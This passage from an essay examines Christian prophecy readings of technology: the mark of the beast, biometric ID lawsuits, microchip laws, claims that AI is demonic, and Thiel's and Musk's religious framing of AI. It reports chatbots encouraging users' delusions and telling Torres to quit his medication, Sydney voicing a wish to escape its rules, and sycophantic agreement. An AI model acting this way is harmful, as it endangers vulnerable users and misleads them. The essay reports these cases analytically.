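The prediction depends on a futurist reading, but other readings place the ban on trade in John's own time. Bible Gateway's *What Is the Mark of the Beast?* points out that many Roman coins alluded to the emperor's divinity, in response to people who see a sophisticated banking system in the passage. A merchant in one of John's seven cities could do little business without handling these coins. On this reading, the first readers would have understood the passage without reference to any machine.

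Writers have claimed for decades that control has only just become feasible. Lindsey thought in 1970 that a single number for every transaction could arrive "in the near future". Jeremiah (2011), in *Financial Signs of the End-Times*, asked whether the technology to fulfill the prophecy was available "right now". Bible Prophecy in Action's *Technology and the Mark of the Beast* (2026) contrasts the present with the centuries in which such a system seemed out of reach. Computers have made it easier to monitor trade, so the later writers have a better case than the earlier ones, but a writer in 2050 will probably have a better case than those writing in 2026.

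The conclusion would not follow even if the technology were ready, because people would have built it anyway. Suppose a believer thinks the prophecy has a 10% chance of coming true within a generation. Suppose also that universal electronic payment is certain to appear if the prophecy comes true, and 90% likely to appear otherwise, because banks and shops find it convenient. The arrival of such payment should then raise the believer's estimate only to about 11% (0.10 ÷ [0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90]). Strong evidence would be a development that is unlikely unless the prophecy is true, such as a payment company requiring its customers to worship a head of state.

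Claims that a particular technology *is* the mark have a poor record. Barcodes have been on groceries for half a century, and buying groceries still doesn't require worship. A University of Virginia Library display of older candidates includes *Fiber Optics: The Eye of Antichrist* (1979) and *Y2K=666?* (1998), about the computer fault that people feared would strike in 2000. Snopes rated false a 2004 rumor that the Mondex smart card would be replaced by chips implanted in people's heads and hands.

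Claims that a technology *prepares* for the mark survive such failures, because believers can reinterpret a harmless barcode as a step toward the chip, and the chip as a step toward digital ID. Stancil concludes that Lindsey's system looks rigid but is capable of "almost endless mutations", partly because Lindsey uses words such as "may" and "could". For example, Lindsey wrote that all the end-times events could take place within forty years or so of Israel's founding in 1948. American Vision, a Christian organization critical of such predictions, counts this as a failed forecast.

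A defender can fairly answer that a worldwide system would take decades to build, so we should expect partial steps. Cash has indeed become less important. But that trend concerns payment, and the mark also involves worship. In Lindsey's account, a person receives it "only if he swears allegiance to the Dictator as being God". By that standard, nobody could get the mark by accident from a vaccine or a supermarket scanner.

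### Could one system shut people out of trade?

If banks, employers and shops all relied on one identity system, whoever controlled it could exclude people from economic life. This claim in the prophecy can be true whether or not Revelation predicts anything.

Something like this happened on a small scale to Kaye Beach, a Christian in Oklahoma. In 2011 she refused the high-resolution photograph that the state required for a driver's license, because facial recognition software could use it to identify her. FindLaw quotes her as objecting to "a global system of identification and financial control that ties to our bodies". The Rutherford Institute's *Oklahoma Moves to Enact Law Accommodating Religious Objections to Biometric Photo Requirement* lists things she could not do without a valid license, including use her debit card, collect prescription medicines and rent a hotel room. The institute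 represented her in court, so this is her side's account, but the problem it describes is an ordinary one. Other organizations had come to treat Oklahoma's permit to drive as a general proof of identity.

Payment systems can exclude people more directly. When a customer pays by card, the customer's bank approves or refuses the payment. The bank can therefore block all of that person's payments with its cards without an implanted chip, a tattoo or AI. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze the accounts of people involved in truckers' protests. They could still use any cash they had and challenge the government in court.

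A reader commenting on the Universal Life Church article thought the prophecy needed three more steps, namely removing cash, putting a chip in the body and tying the chip to permission to buy and sell. The chip is unnecessary, since a phone, a card or a face could serve the same purpose. The other two steps matter much more. None of the technologies that prophecy writers have named would be enough to exclude a person from all trade:

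| Technology | What it identifies or does | What exclusion would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode | Identifies a type of product | A separate way to identify the buyer |
| Implanted RFID chip | Identifies its carrier to a nearby reader | Readers in every shop, linked to accounts |
| Vaccination record | Shows that someone has had an injection | A rule that every shop must check it |
| Digital ID | Proves who someone is to many services | Banks and shops that must refuse certain people |
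| Central bank digital currency | Moves money issued directly by the state | An end to cash, and power to block accounts |
| Brain implant | Reads or stimulates brain activity | A link to payments, and near-universal use |
| AI | Finds patterns in records, faces and messages | Control of accounts, or officials who act on its results |

Digital ID and digital currency deserve the most attention, because a government could combine them. But a digital ID that people may replace with a paper document gives officials less power than a compulsory one, and a digital currency that works offline, like cash, would be harder to block. A government may also decide not to build a system that is feasible. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to create a central bank digital currency.

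Any computer can refuse a payment by checking a name against a list, even without AI. AI would mainly be used to decide who goes on the list, for instance by inferring people's politics from their purchases. As with license plate alerts, even rare errors would affect many people. Wrongly flagging 0.01% of 260 million adults would block 26,000 people from making payments.

John Whitehead, president of the Rutherford Institute, argues that it makes no difference whether people call a biometric ID the mark of the beast or "the long arm of Big Brother", because the outcome is government control either way. But the choice of explanation affects the remedy. Laws may delay but cannot prevent a system that fulfills a prophecy, whereas legislatures can respond to a policy by protecting cash, requiring alternatives to digital ID and requiring a hearing before anyone freezes an account. The ACLU of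 Oklahoma made a secular case against the same biometric ID photographs, warning in a piece by Newell that most Oklahomans did not know how much biometric data they were giving the state.

### Religious objections in court

American courts have considered such beliefs without deciding whether they are true. Beverly Butcher Jr. had worked for more than 35 years at a coal mine in West Virginia when its owner, Consol Energy, introduced a scanner that recorded attendance by measuring workers' hands. Butcher, an evangelical Christian, asked for an exemption. According to Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the Beast Workplace Concerns Lead to Half Million Dollar Verdict*, he accepted that the scanner would not give him the mark, but called it "a device leading up to that time". The company offered to let him scan his left hand, since Revelation mentions the right. It also produced a letter from the manufacturer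 denying that the scanner assigned the mark of the beast, but Butcher retired in protest.

Butcher then learned that the company let workers with injured hands enter a number on a keypad. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, sued on his behalf. EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015) reports a total award of $586,860. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017 and said that neither an employer nor a court should question "the correctness or even the plausibility" of his beliefs. His sincerity mattered, as did the fact that the keypad would have cost the company nothing extra.

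Beach lost her case the same year. According to Midpage's summary, *Beach v. Oklahoma Department of Public Safety* (2017), the state's supreme court found no evidence that Oklahoma had substantially burdened her religious practice. It considered her fears of international data sharing and future chips speculative, and held that the case was moot because she had already given the state her photographs and fingerprints at earlier renewals.

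Butcher and Beach both objected to an existing technology because of what it might lead to. Butcher won under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires employers to accommodate a sincere belief unless this causes undue hardship. Beach lost under an Oklahoma law that first required her to prove a substantial burden. The outcomes are therefore not evidence of whether hand scanners prepare for the Antichrist or whether biometric databases are safe.

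Employers now receive similar requests about AI. *Navigating Religious Accommodation Requests and Legal Risk* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, lists the mark of the beast among religious objections to AI, along with idolatry and beliefs about humanity's role in creation. Other grounds seem more common. Lawyers told HR Dive (2026) that most religious objections concern AI's environmental impact or the loss of human decision-making. *Employees' religious objection to using AI for work* (2026), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes an employer that excused a Unitarian Universalist from using AI in her programming.

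There is still little case law on AI. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer who refuses a religious request must show that granting it would substantially burden the business. That favors employees, but an exemption may become harder to grant where AI is part of nearly every task. Bloomberg Government's *Frontline Health Workers Lose Ground in Religious Vaccine Cases* (2025) found that, even after *Groff*, medical workers who had sought exemptions from COVID-19 vaccination were struggling to get their cases before juries.

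### Laws against compulsory microchips

Fear of the mark has also reached state legislatures, usually together with concern about privacy. In 2010 Virginia's House of Delegates voted 88 to 9 to stop employers and insurers from requiring implanted tracking devices. The bill's sponsor, Mark Cole, cited both privacy and Revelation, telling The Washington Post, "Some people think these computer chips might be that mark" (Avlon, *Antichrist Politics*). The bill died in the state Senate.

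Other states have passed such laws for secular reasons. On March 11, 2026, Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, signed a law banning employers from requiring microchip implants. He said microchipping could become a way "to control or monitor employee behavior", according to Route Fifty's *Businesses can't require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026). Fortune (2026) lists 13 other states with laws on the subject. Nevada prohibits even voluntary implants for workers, and Alabama makes violating its law a felony.

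These laws address a problem that had barely arisen. In July 2024 the Carnegie Council (2024) knew of no American employer that had forced implants on its workers. In the best-known case, in 2017, the Wisconsin company Three Square Market offered employees an optional chip the size of a grain of rice that let them open doors and pay at the vending machine. The laws do prevent employers from pressuring reluctant workers, but they don't cover the cards, phones and facial recognition that could exclude people from trade more easily than a chip.

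### Watchfulness and its critics

Many Christians reject the search for a device. Bible Study Tools' *The Mark of the Beast* (October 2026) acknowledges that Christians have no solid consensus on what the mark is or when it will appear. Scholar's Corner understands the mark as allegiance to a human ruler and system of government, which needs no physical sign. The next chapter of Revelation supports this reading because it describes followers of Christ with his name and his Father's name on their foreheads, and few readers expect those names to be a tattoo or a chip.

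Some Christians who expect the prophecy to be fulfilled literally also do not identify the mark with a technology. Amazing Facts' *Are Digital IDs the Mark of the Beast?* follows the Seventh-day Adventist view that the mark concerns whom people worship and on which day. It holds that nobody has the mark now, but that governments will probably use digital ID to enforce economic penalties against people who keep the Saturday Sabbath. On this view, digital ID is a means of enforcement and not the mark itself, so a Christian can carry a digital ID without fear of damnation and still oppose making it compulsory.

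Believers who defend watchfulness point out that Jesus told his disciples to keep watch. Lindsey thought the best way to show that Scripture was relevant and urgent was to apply it to the "signs of the times", but he warned readers not to guess which living politician might be the Antichrist. John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford, is also cautious about linking technology to prophecy. In Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation*, he finds the link between a mark and the freedom to trade "rather chilling" in the light of AI and China's social credit system, but says he is not one of the "speculators that know exactly what it means".

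Lennox's kind of watchfulness is no easier to test than Lindsey's, but people who follow it give up less if they turn out to be wrong. They can wait until a ruler demands worship, whereas someone who believes that a vaccine or a driver's license already leads to the mark may give up medical protection or the use of a bank card now, relying on a method that has been wrong about barcodes, fiber optics and the year 2000.

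## Claims that AI is demonic or the Antichrist

Most writers who connect AI with the mark of the beast expect a human ruler to use it as equipment. Some Christians go further and believe that evil spirits already speak through AI, or that AI is itself one of the figures in Revelation. Headlines often merge these beliefs with milder ones, although people make at least four different claims:

- Spirits communicate with people through chatbots.
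- AI is the Antichrist, the false prophet who serves him, or the speaking image in Revelation 13.
- AI is a tool that Satan or evil people can use.
- The people who make AI are spiritually corrupt.

Some people who call AI demonic mean literally that evil spirits act through it, for example in chatbots. Others speak of demons as a metaphor, as Elon Musk did when he compared building AI to summoning a demon. A person can also call AI a dangerous tool, or its makers corrupt, without believing that any spirit is involved.

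### Who makes each claim

The conservative American writer Rod Dreher did much to publicize the idea that spirits speak through chatbots. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) says he argues that chatbots link people to real demons, but his own wording is more tentative. *Are there really demons in the machine?* (Brown, 2025) quotes him on C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, in which scientists consult a severed head that is really a portal for demons: "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part."

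In *AI*, an essay for the newspaper Evangelicals Now, the medical ethicist John Wyatt (2026) says he has become convinced that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can on occasion be "a conduit for evil and occult powers". He considers talk of human extinction overblown.

In a passage quoted by the skeptical blog Roll to Disbelieve (2025), the English pastor Tim Suffield suspects that calling AI an actual demon is "a category mistake". He still thinks that people who use AI are "almost certainly" dealing with spiritual powers, which influence both the user and the technology. In his most famous line, which Al-Sibai quotes in *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic*, he asks more bluntly why AI would not be full of demons if the air is.

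Few of the prominent pastors who connect AI with the end times call it the Antichrist. A BBC feature, republished in Bosnia as Oslobođenje's *Ljudi koji veruju da je veštačka inteligencija Antihrist* (2026), is headlined "People who believe that artificial intelligence is the Antichrist". But Philip Anthony Mitchell, a pastor in Atlanta, predicted only that AI would play a large part in the end of the world, and the pastor Mike Signorelli called it an integral part of how the Antichrist arrives. Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor who has written a book about AI, goes further and considers AI a serious candidate for the Antichrist, though he does not know for certain who or what the Antichrist is.

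The American megachurch pastor Greg Laurie rejects the claim that AI is the Antichrist. In *Is AI the Antichrist?*, Laurie (2026) writes that the Antichrist will be "a real, literal person", though he thinks advances in AI and robotics make the speaking image of Revelation 13 easier to imagine. Laurie, who uses AI himself, also points out that "antichrist" can mean "instead of Christ", and applies the word to people who turn to AI for the guidance and companionship he believes they should seek from God. Jimmy Evans, who also expects a human Antichrist, told a Christian television program that the commercial release of AI was "announcing the arrival of the Antichrist", according to The Western Journal's *Artificial Intelligence, the Antichrist and the End Times*.

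Christian sources that say AI could serve evil differ in how alarmed they are. Koinonia House, a ministry that teaches prophecy, suggests in *Be Careful, Little Minds, What You Code* that AI could be Satan's "conductor" in a system that tracks every transaction. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* agrees that people can use AI for evil, but tells Christians not to fear it because God controls history. It recommends checking AI's output against Scripture, as believers should do with any other teaching.

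*Vance Sees 'Really Weird, Dark Spiritual Energy' Around AI* (Elizabeth Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Christian podcaster asked U.S. Vice President JD Vance whether he had ever felt an evil presence in a room. Vance, who used to invest in Silicon Valley companies, replied that some companies give one a feeling of "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". He gave the example of employees who hold a burial ceremony when their company retires an AI model, and apparently cry. Crying at such a ceremony would be evidence of attachment to a product rather than of evil, and the only funeral that the article confirms is one that fans held in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

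Vance also said it was "kind of satanic" that chatbots always tell people they are right, because users then stop responding to what other people want and need. This complaint is more substantial than the one about funerals, and it doesn't depend on a belief in Satan.

### Zack Duncan's test of an image generator

Zack Duncan, a self-described biblical Christian author who often uses AI, thought he had found signs of demonic influence in AI-generated pictures. According to Al-Sibai, he asked Microsoft's Bing image creator for biblical scenes and noticed that, for the parts of the Bible "where satan suffers defeat", the pictures of Satan were cartoonish or otherwise odd. Duncan inferred that the AI was protecting Satan from "bad PR".

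Al-Sibai thinks a content filter is a better explanation. Companies that run image generators try to block hateful, violent or disturbing pictures. A filter may refuse a request, or the system may soften the wording before it generates an image. Duncan got strange pictures when he used the word "Satan" but could easily avoid this by rewording his requests. A filter for violence could also affect scenes of Satan's defeat in particular, since in Revelation he is thrown into a lake of fire.

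A model's training pictures offer another explanation. National Geographic's *The hellish history of the devil* (2018) describes how early Christians regarded pagan gods as evil spirits and artists later gave the devil the horns and hooves of the Greek god Pan. Halloween costumes, cartoons and sports logos now repeat that figure. An image generator trained on captioned pictures would learn to associate "Satan" with all of these, so a cartoonish devil may simply be typical of the pictures it learned from.

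A planned test could distinguish between these explanations, which a few striking pictures cannot do. An experimenter would request perhaps 50 pictures for each of several scenes, because the same request produces a different picture every time. People who did not know the purpose of the test would then rate each picture as odd or normal. The experimenter would also try a model without any filter, which is possible with some image generators that people can run on their own computers. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

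| Request | Filter on the word "Satan" | Filter on violence | Cartoonish training pictures | Spirit protecting Satan's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angel throws Satan into a lake of fire | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| Satan sits in triumph on a throne | Odd | Normal | Odd | Normal |
| An angel throws a winged rebel into a lake of fire | Normal | Odd | Normal | Odd |
| David cuts off Goliath's head | Normal | Odd | Normal | Normal |
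| An angel throws Satan into a lake of fire, with no filter | Normal | Normal | Odd | Odd |

Every explanation predicts the same result for Duncan's original request (the first row), so his rewording is more informative. A spirit concerned for Satan's reputation would presumably recognize him without his name and spoil the reworded pictures too. Those pictures succeeded, which is consistent with a filter on the word or a pattern learned from training pictures. If Duncan replied that the spirit lets some pictures through to avoid detection, his theory would be compatible with any result, and no experiment could support it.

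Christianity Today (2024) published a more methodical test of how AI depicts Ezekiel's visions. The author specified that GPT-4 Turbo interpreted each request and DALL-E 3 drew the picture, and examined the results for bias and limitations. Either model can introduce a mistake, so a strange picture does not prove that the image generator misunderstood the request.

In 2022, the artist Steph Swanson produced a more frightening picture than Duncan's while experimenting with negative prompts, which ask for the opposite of a description. The Washington Stand's *Viral 'AI Demon' Says More about Ourselves Than Anything Else* (2024) explains that she asked for the opposite of Marlon Brando and got something like a logo with meaningless words. When she asked for the opposite of those words, she got a miserable-looking woman with red cheeks and sunken eyes, whom she named Loab. According to the Christian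 magazine Mere Orthodoxy, Loab kept reappearing when Swanson "crossbred" the pictures, sometimes in scenes too gruesome to publish.

A negative prompt specifies what a model should avoid but not what it should draw, so the result is likely to be arbitrary. A distinctive face can easily persist when someone makes new pictures partly from old ones. This doesn't explain why the model produced that particular woman, but attributing her to a demon doesn't explain it either without a reason why a demon would choose her.

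### Why a chatbot can seem possessed

A chatbot writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the conversation so far. It learned which words are likely from an enormous amount of human writing, including ghost stories, accounts of exorcism and science fiction about machines that want to be free. If a person asks a chatbot whether it is a spirit, the exchange resembles the beginning of a ghost story, where the mysterious voice usually says yes. The chatbot may therefore say yes too, and it can then continue the role fluently for hours.

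The order of the questions matters when a chatbot says it is a demon. Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?*, by the theologian Anthony Costello, retells a story from John Daniel Davidson's book *Pagan America*. A chatbot that imitated celebrities told a 13-year-old boy that its father was Satan. It claimed to be thousands of years old and promised not to torture or kill him. Costello notes that we know little about what the boy had typed. RealClearReligion describes what appears to be the same conversation, which Dreher publicized in 2023. In this account, the boy asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit, and after some back and forth it said it was a demon.

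The journalist Kevin Roose had a similar experience with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. In a conversation of more than two hours, it called itself Sydney, its code name during development. Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden, dark side of a personality. The chatbot replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive, and later insisted that Roose did not love his wife. Roose found this deeply unsettling, but concluded that Sydney was not sentient. He suspected that it was drawing on science fiction, or that his questions had made unhinged answers more likely.

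Training can also make chatbots agree with their users, because human raters often prefer answers that support what they already think. A user who suspects a spirit is present may therefore get encouragement where a friend would express doubt. This can feel like independent confirmation, although the chatbot is partly repeating the user's own idea.

Unpredictability adds to the impression of a hidden mind. The software usually picks among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get a dull answer one day and an alarming one the next. Even the engineers cannot fully explain why a model produced a given sentence. Wyatt accurately calls the workings of these models "occult" in the literal sense of "hidden", but this is no more evidence of a demon than our not knowing exactly why a particular storm formed where it did.

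Anyone with a downloadable model can test one version of the possession claim, that a spirit interferes with a computer's calculations. They can fix the model's random choices, run the same conversation on two computers and compare the replies. If the replies match, apart from differences caused by rounding, the model's stored numbers and the text of the conversation are enough to produce them. Interference on one computer would cause a mismatch. The test can't detect the kind of influence Suffield has in mind, because a spirit could have influenced the people who wrote the training text or the person typing the questions.

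### Chatbots and spiritual delusions

Some users have come to believe in the spirit, with serious consequences. Brown retells several cases from a June 2025 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill. In one, a man named Torres, who had recently had a bad breakup, asked ChatGPT whether we live in a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*. ChatGPT replied that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see little of other people, and he did. He began to doubt ChatGPT when it said he could fly if he truly believed he could. The chatbot then said it had lied, but Torres still thinks he is in contact with a sentient AI.

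A lonely mother of two small children came to believe she was discovering "interdimensional communication" through a chatbot. She had a master's degree in social work and insisted she knew what mental illness looked like. Within three months, police had charged her with domestic assault and her husband had begun divorcing her. Another user, Alexander Taylor, who was mentally ill, loved a chatbot persona called Juliet and believed OpenAI had killed her. Police shot and killed him in a confrontation.

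These cases do not show how often chatbots cause delusions. Journalists look for extreme stories, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. But the chatbot's contribution is hard to dismiss in Torres's case, because it gave him specific and dangerous instructions. It could do so without malice, since a system that follows the user's cues and keeps the conversation going will sometimes elaborate on a delusion that the user introduced.

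Brown suggests that talk of demons could help some users. A person who already believes that the world is full of spirits might stop trusting a chatbot on learning that some spirits are malevolent deceivers. But the warning could also backfire, since it confirms that something supernatural is there. Al-Sibai says that Christians who fear demonic AI resemble the users who think a chatbot is an alien or an emergent intelligence, and differ mainly in having a name for it. Telling a frightened user how a chatbot picks up cues avoids confirming a belief in the supernatural.

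### The theological case

Christians who believe in demons have a better argument than Duncan's pictures or the boy's conversation, and it does not depend on a computer malfunctioning. Early Christian writers, whom Costello quotes at length, agreed with the prophets that pagan idols were lifeless wood and stone, but believed that demons used them to attract worship and deceive people. Minucius Felix wrote that impure spirits lurk under statues, and Athenagoras that a demon who plots against a man first injures his mind. On this view, explaining how a chatbot predicts words would not show who was using it, just as explaining how a statue was carved would not show who was using the statue.

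According to culturedopinion's *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought angels and demons could act on people in two ways. They could move matter to create an appearance that everybody sees, or work on one person's imagination to create a private vision. A demon that worked through a chatbot in the second way would not need to alter any software.

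The British author Paul Kingsnorth argues that demons would choose technology because they want to draw people away from God, and technology is the best way to get our attention. The pastor Casey Shutt, who presents this argument in Mere Orthodoxy, connects it with the Tower of Babel, where people used the technology of their day to build a kingdom apart from God, and with Paul's statement in Ephesians 6 that Christians struggle against more than flesh and blood. Shutt also observes that many fears about AI, including faked videos, false romances and students' essays, involve deception, which the Bible associates with Satan, the "father of lies".

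Wyatt sees the danger in AI companionship. He cites a July 2025 survey in which 72% of 1,000 American teenagers had used AI for companionship at some time. He suggests that an AI friend that is always patient, encouraging and available could be a technological imitation of the Holy Spirit. But he considers a simulated person a lie at root, and he says its training has "contaminated" it with humanity's cruelty and abuse. He wants churches to teach about demons again, and he believes people can use AI for redemptive purposes once it is free of evil spiritual influence.

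A Christian who believes that demons exist, seek to deceive and can influence people through objects can reasonably conclude that demons probably use AI, since so many people confide in it. But the same reasoning applies equally to newspapers, telephones and sermons, so it gives no reason to think that demons are more active in AI than elsewhere. The evidence of deception adds little support, because people also deceive for ordinary reasons, such as to get money or good grades.

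Some of the best objections come from other Christians. Faithroot's *AI and demons* (2023) agrees with Suffield that the physical and the spiritual belong together, but denies that this makes demons likely, since humans are both physical and spiritual and most are not possessed. Faithroot sees the danger in the fallible and sinful people who design AI and write the text it learns from. Compelling Truth adds that demons in the Bible possess only people and animals, although it doesn't rule out that they could possess technology. Costello counters that a demon able to enter a pig might enter an intelligent machine. But a pig is a living creature with a mind, and whether a chatbot has one is part of the dispute.

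Patheos' *Are There Spirits In AI?*, written from a Pagan perspective, criticizes Dreher for assuming that every spirit must come from either the Christian God or the Devil. A Pagan and an evangelical could read the same eerie transcript and identify different beings, which suggests that the identification depends mostly on the reader's prior beliefs.

The culturedopinion essay compares AI's effects to demonic possession without claiming that AI is literally demonic. Its author, who has taught a seminar on angels, demons and AI, does not find a world of constant spiritual warfare plausible, but thinks possession is a good model for what happens when technology manipulates people's attention and beliefs until their choices are no longer fully their own. The author writes that one might call this demonic "in a poetical mood".

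### N. T. Wright and the many Antichrists

The British New Testament scholar N. T. Wright is worried about AI but objects to the search for an Antichrist. The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (December 1, 2026) reports on a podcast in which his co-host asked whether the Antichrist could be "an algorithm". Wright called this "a very American question" and said it goes with dispensational speculation about the end times, of which Britain has "almost none". He also recalled an Oxford lecture on the Antichrist by the investor Peter Thiel, whom he has met.

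Wright's more important point is that the question depends on a particular way of reading Revelation, since a question is not bad just because it is American. If the beasts stand for Rome or for oppressive power in general, nobody needs to work out which machine fulfills the prophecy. He would rather ask what people are responsible for. In his view, God made human beings to take care of the world, so Christians should refuse to hand all of that work over to AI. He compared present fears with those of nuclear war in the 1950s, and recommended praying for wise leaders and a wise use of technology.

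His description of Britain is more accurate about the Antichrist than about demons, since Suffield, Kingsnorth and Wyatt are all British and all believe that spiritual powers may be at work in AI. Britain has shown interest in the Antichrist in the past, though. Seen and Unseen recounts that during the Napoleonic Wars, the country's ruling elite cast Napoleon as the Antichrist and presented Protestant Britain as the new Israel.

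Americans have since proposed many other candidates for the Antichrist. Jeffrey C. Pugh, a professor at Elon University, told the BBC that his grandmother thought it was President Franklin Roosevelt, who had taken office during the Depression and whose New Deal seemed revolutionary. During the Cold War the candidates were the Soviet Union and communism, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, some Christians named Islam. Pugh concludes that people project the fears of their own time onto the end-times story.

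Noreen Herzfeld, a professor who specializes in AI and the ethics of technology, says claims that AI is demonic or the Antichrist appeal to people now because talk of the end times flourishes when society changes quickly. People hear both that AI will take their jobs and that it has a 10% or 15% chance of destroying everyone. In her account, prophecy places these events in God's plan and gives believers something to do, because they can ask how to be on the side of good.

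Roosevelt, the Soviet Union and a chatbot have little in common as candidates except that they frightened people. We would expect such a list if readers started with what they feared and then looked for a match in the text.

### How common the belief is

Nobody knows how many people believe that demons act through AI. Al-Sibai writes of a "growing subset" of Christians without giving a number, and none of the other writers cites a representative survey. Roll to Disbelieve mentions a 2023 poll in an Orthodox Christian forum on Reddit, in which more people said that demons could possess AI than said they could not. The respondents were forum members who chose to vote, so they may differ greatly from other Orthodox Christians, and even more from Americans in general. Pew's survey on the end times did not cover AI.

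Anecdotal evidence suggests that churchgoers are worried about AI. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), an October article in The Wall Street Journal, describes a sermon in which Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Members had been asking him about AI, and he said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. He thought public predictions of doom led people to conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. If he is correct, warnings from AI researchers may strengthen a religious interpretation that most of those researchers would reject.

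A good survey would need a separate question for each claim. Many Christians believe that Satan can use almost anything, so they could agree that he can use AI without thinking AI is special. A pollster who asked only whether AI is "demonic" might group Laurie, Vance and Wyatt together. But Laurie mainly warns against replacing God with a machine, Vance was describing a feeling about the industry, and only Wyatt says that evil powers sometimes work through the chatbot itself.

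## Religious language among AI builders and their critics

Like preachers, some technology entrepreneurs and investors have described AI in religious terms. They have compared it to a demon, founded a church to worship it and lectured on the Antichrist. They mostly use these images to argue about whether people can keep control of AI and who should have that control.

### Musk's demon

Elon Musk answered a question about AI at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on October 24, 2014. According to the Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and compared this to stories in which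 a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but fails.

Musk's worry about AI seems to have come from philosophy rather than theology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that in August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

The demon metaphor is about overconfidence. Someone starts a process more powerful than himself, trusts his precautions and learns too late that they don't work. Experts who warn about loss of control would agree with that much. But a demon already exists before anyone summons it and wants to do harm, whereas AI systems are built by developers and, in the experts' account, could cause harm without malice. The stories also never explain why the holy water fails, so an engineer cannot learn from them which safeguard to improve.

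Musk asked for oversight of AI, although his demon metaphor, taken strictly, implies that people should not build it at all. He had already joined other investors in putting $40 million into Vicarious, an AI company. He told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" in the field. He later helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

Some Christians have since used the remark to support prophecy. Darrouzet (2026), in *When AI Promises Salvation, Christians Should Pay Attention*, cites it and Roman Yampolskiy's warnings, then lists ways superintelligence could fit the Bible's predictions, from the speaking image to control of all trade. But he still expects the Antichrist to be a human who uses AI as a tool.

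### A church for AI and "magic intelligence in the sky"

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. The church's documents described its purpose as the "realization, acceptance, and worship" of a godhead based on AI. In 2017 he told Wired magazine that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god, though not one that makes lightning or hurricanes. He expected such a system to take charge of the planet and hoped it would treat people as respected elders.

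Levandowski and Musk both doubted that people could control a superintelligence, but Levandowski concluded that people should try to earn its goodwill. Few people joined him. He closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. In 2023 he said he was reviving the church. It is evidence of one engineer's beliefs, but it doesn't show that AI developers generally shared them.

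Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2023 that ChatGPT and the company's other services were only channels to its one real product, "magic intelligence in the sky". This may have been a playful description of cloud computing, since customers use models that run in distant data centers, and Altman did not propose that anyone worship the product. But "magic" is a poor description, because people choose the system's training data, permissions and price. A customer who thinks of it as magic may not ask who made those choices.

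### Peter Thiel's argument

The investor Peter Thiel has made the most elaborate religious argument about AI of anyone in the industry. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and journalists soon obtained recordings. He took the lectures to Paris and Rome in early 2026 and to Nashville that fall.

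Thiel had already explained his main idea in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024. He begins with two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic Antichrist comes to rule the world. Neither explains convincingly why the nations submit to him, which Thiel calls a plot hole. His own explanation is the fear of human extinction, which became realistic only with nuclear weapons. Thiel argues that people who would normally refuse to live under a worldwide surveillance state might accept one in order to survive, if a leader frightened them by talking constantly about Armageddon. He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3.

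Thiel thinks AI makes the problem worse because a government that wanted to stop everyone from building it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He compares such a government, if it covered the whole world, to an East Germany that nobody could leave, and expects very high taxes. He grants that some technologies are dangerous but thinks a society without growth is more dangerous, because people who cannot all become richer will fight over what exists.

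Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds a premise from Thiel's other interviews, his belief that progress has nearly stopped everywhere except in computing. An authority that slowed down AI would therefore bring about the stagnation he fears.

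Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes Thiel as saying in San Francisco that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* points out that Thiel once funded him.

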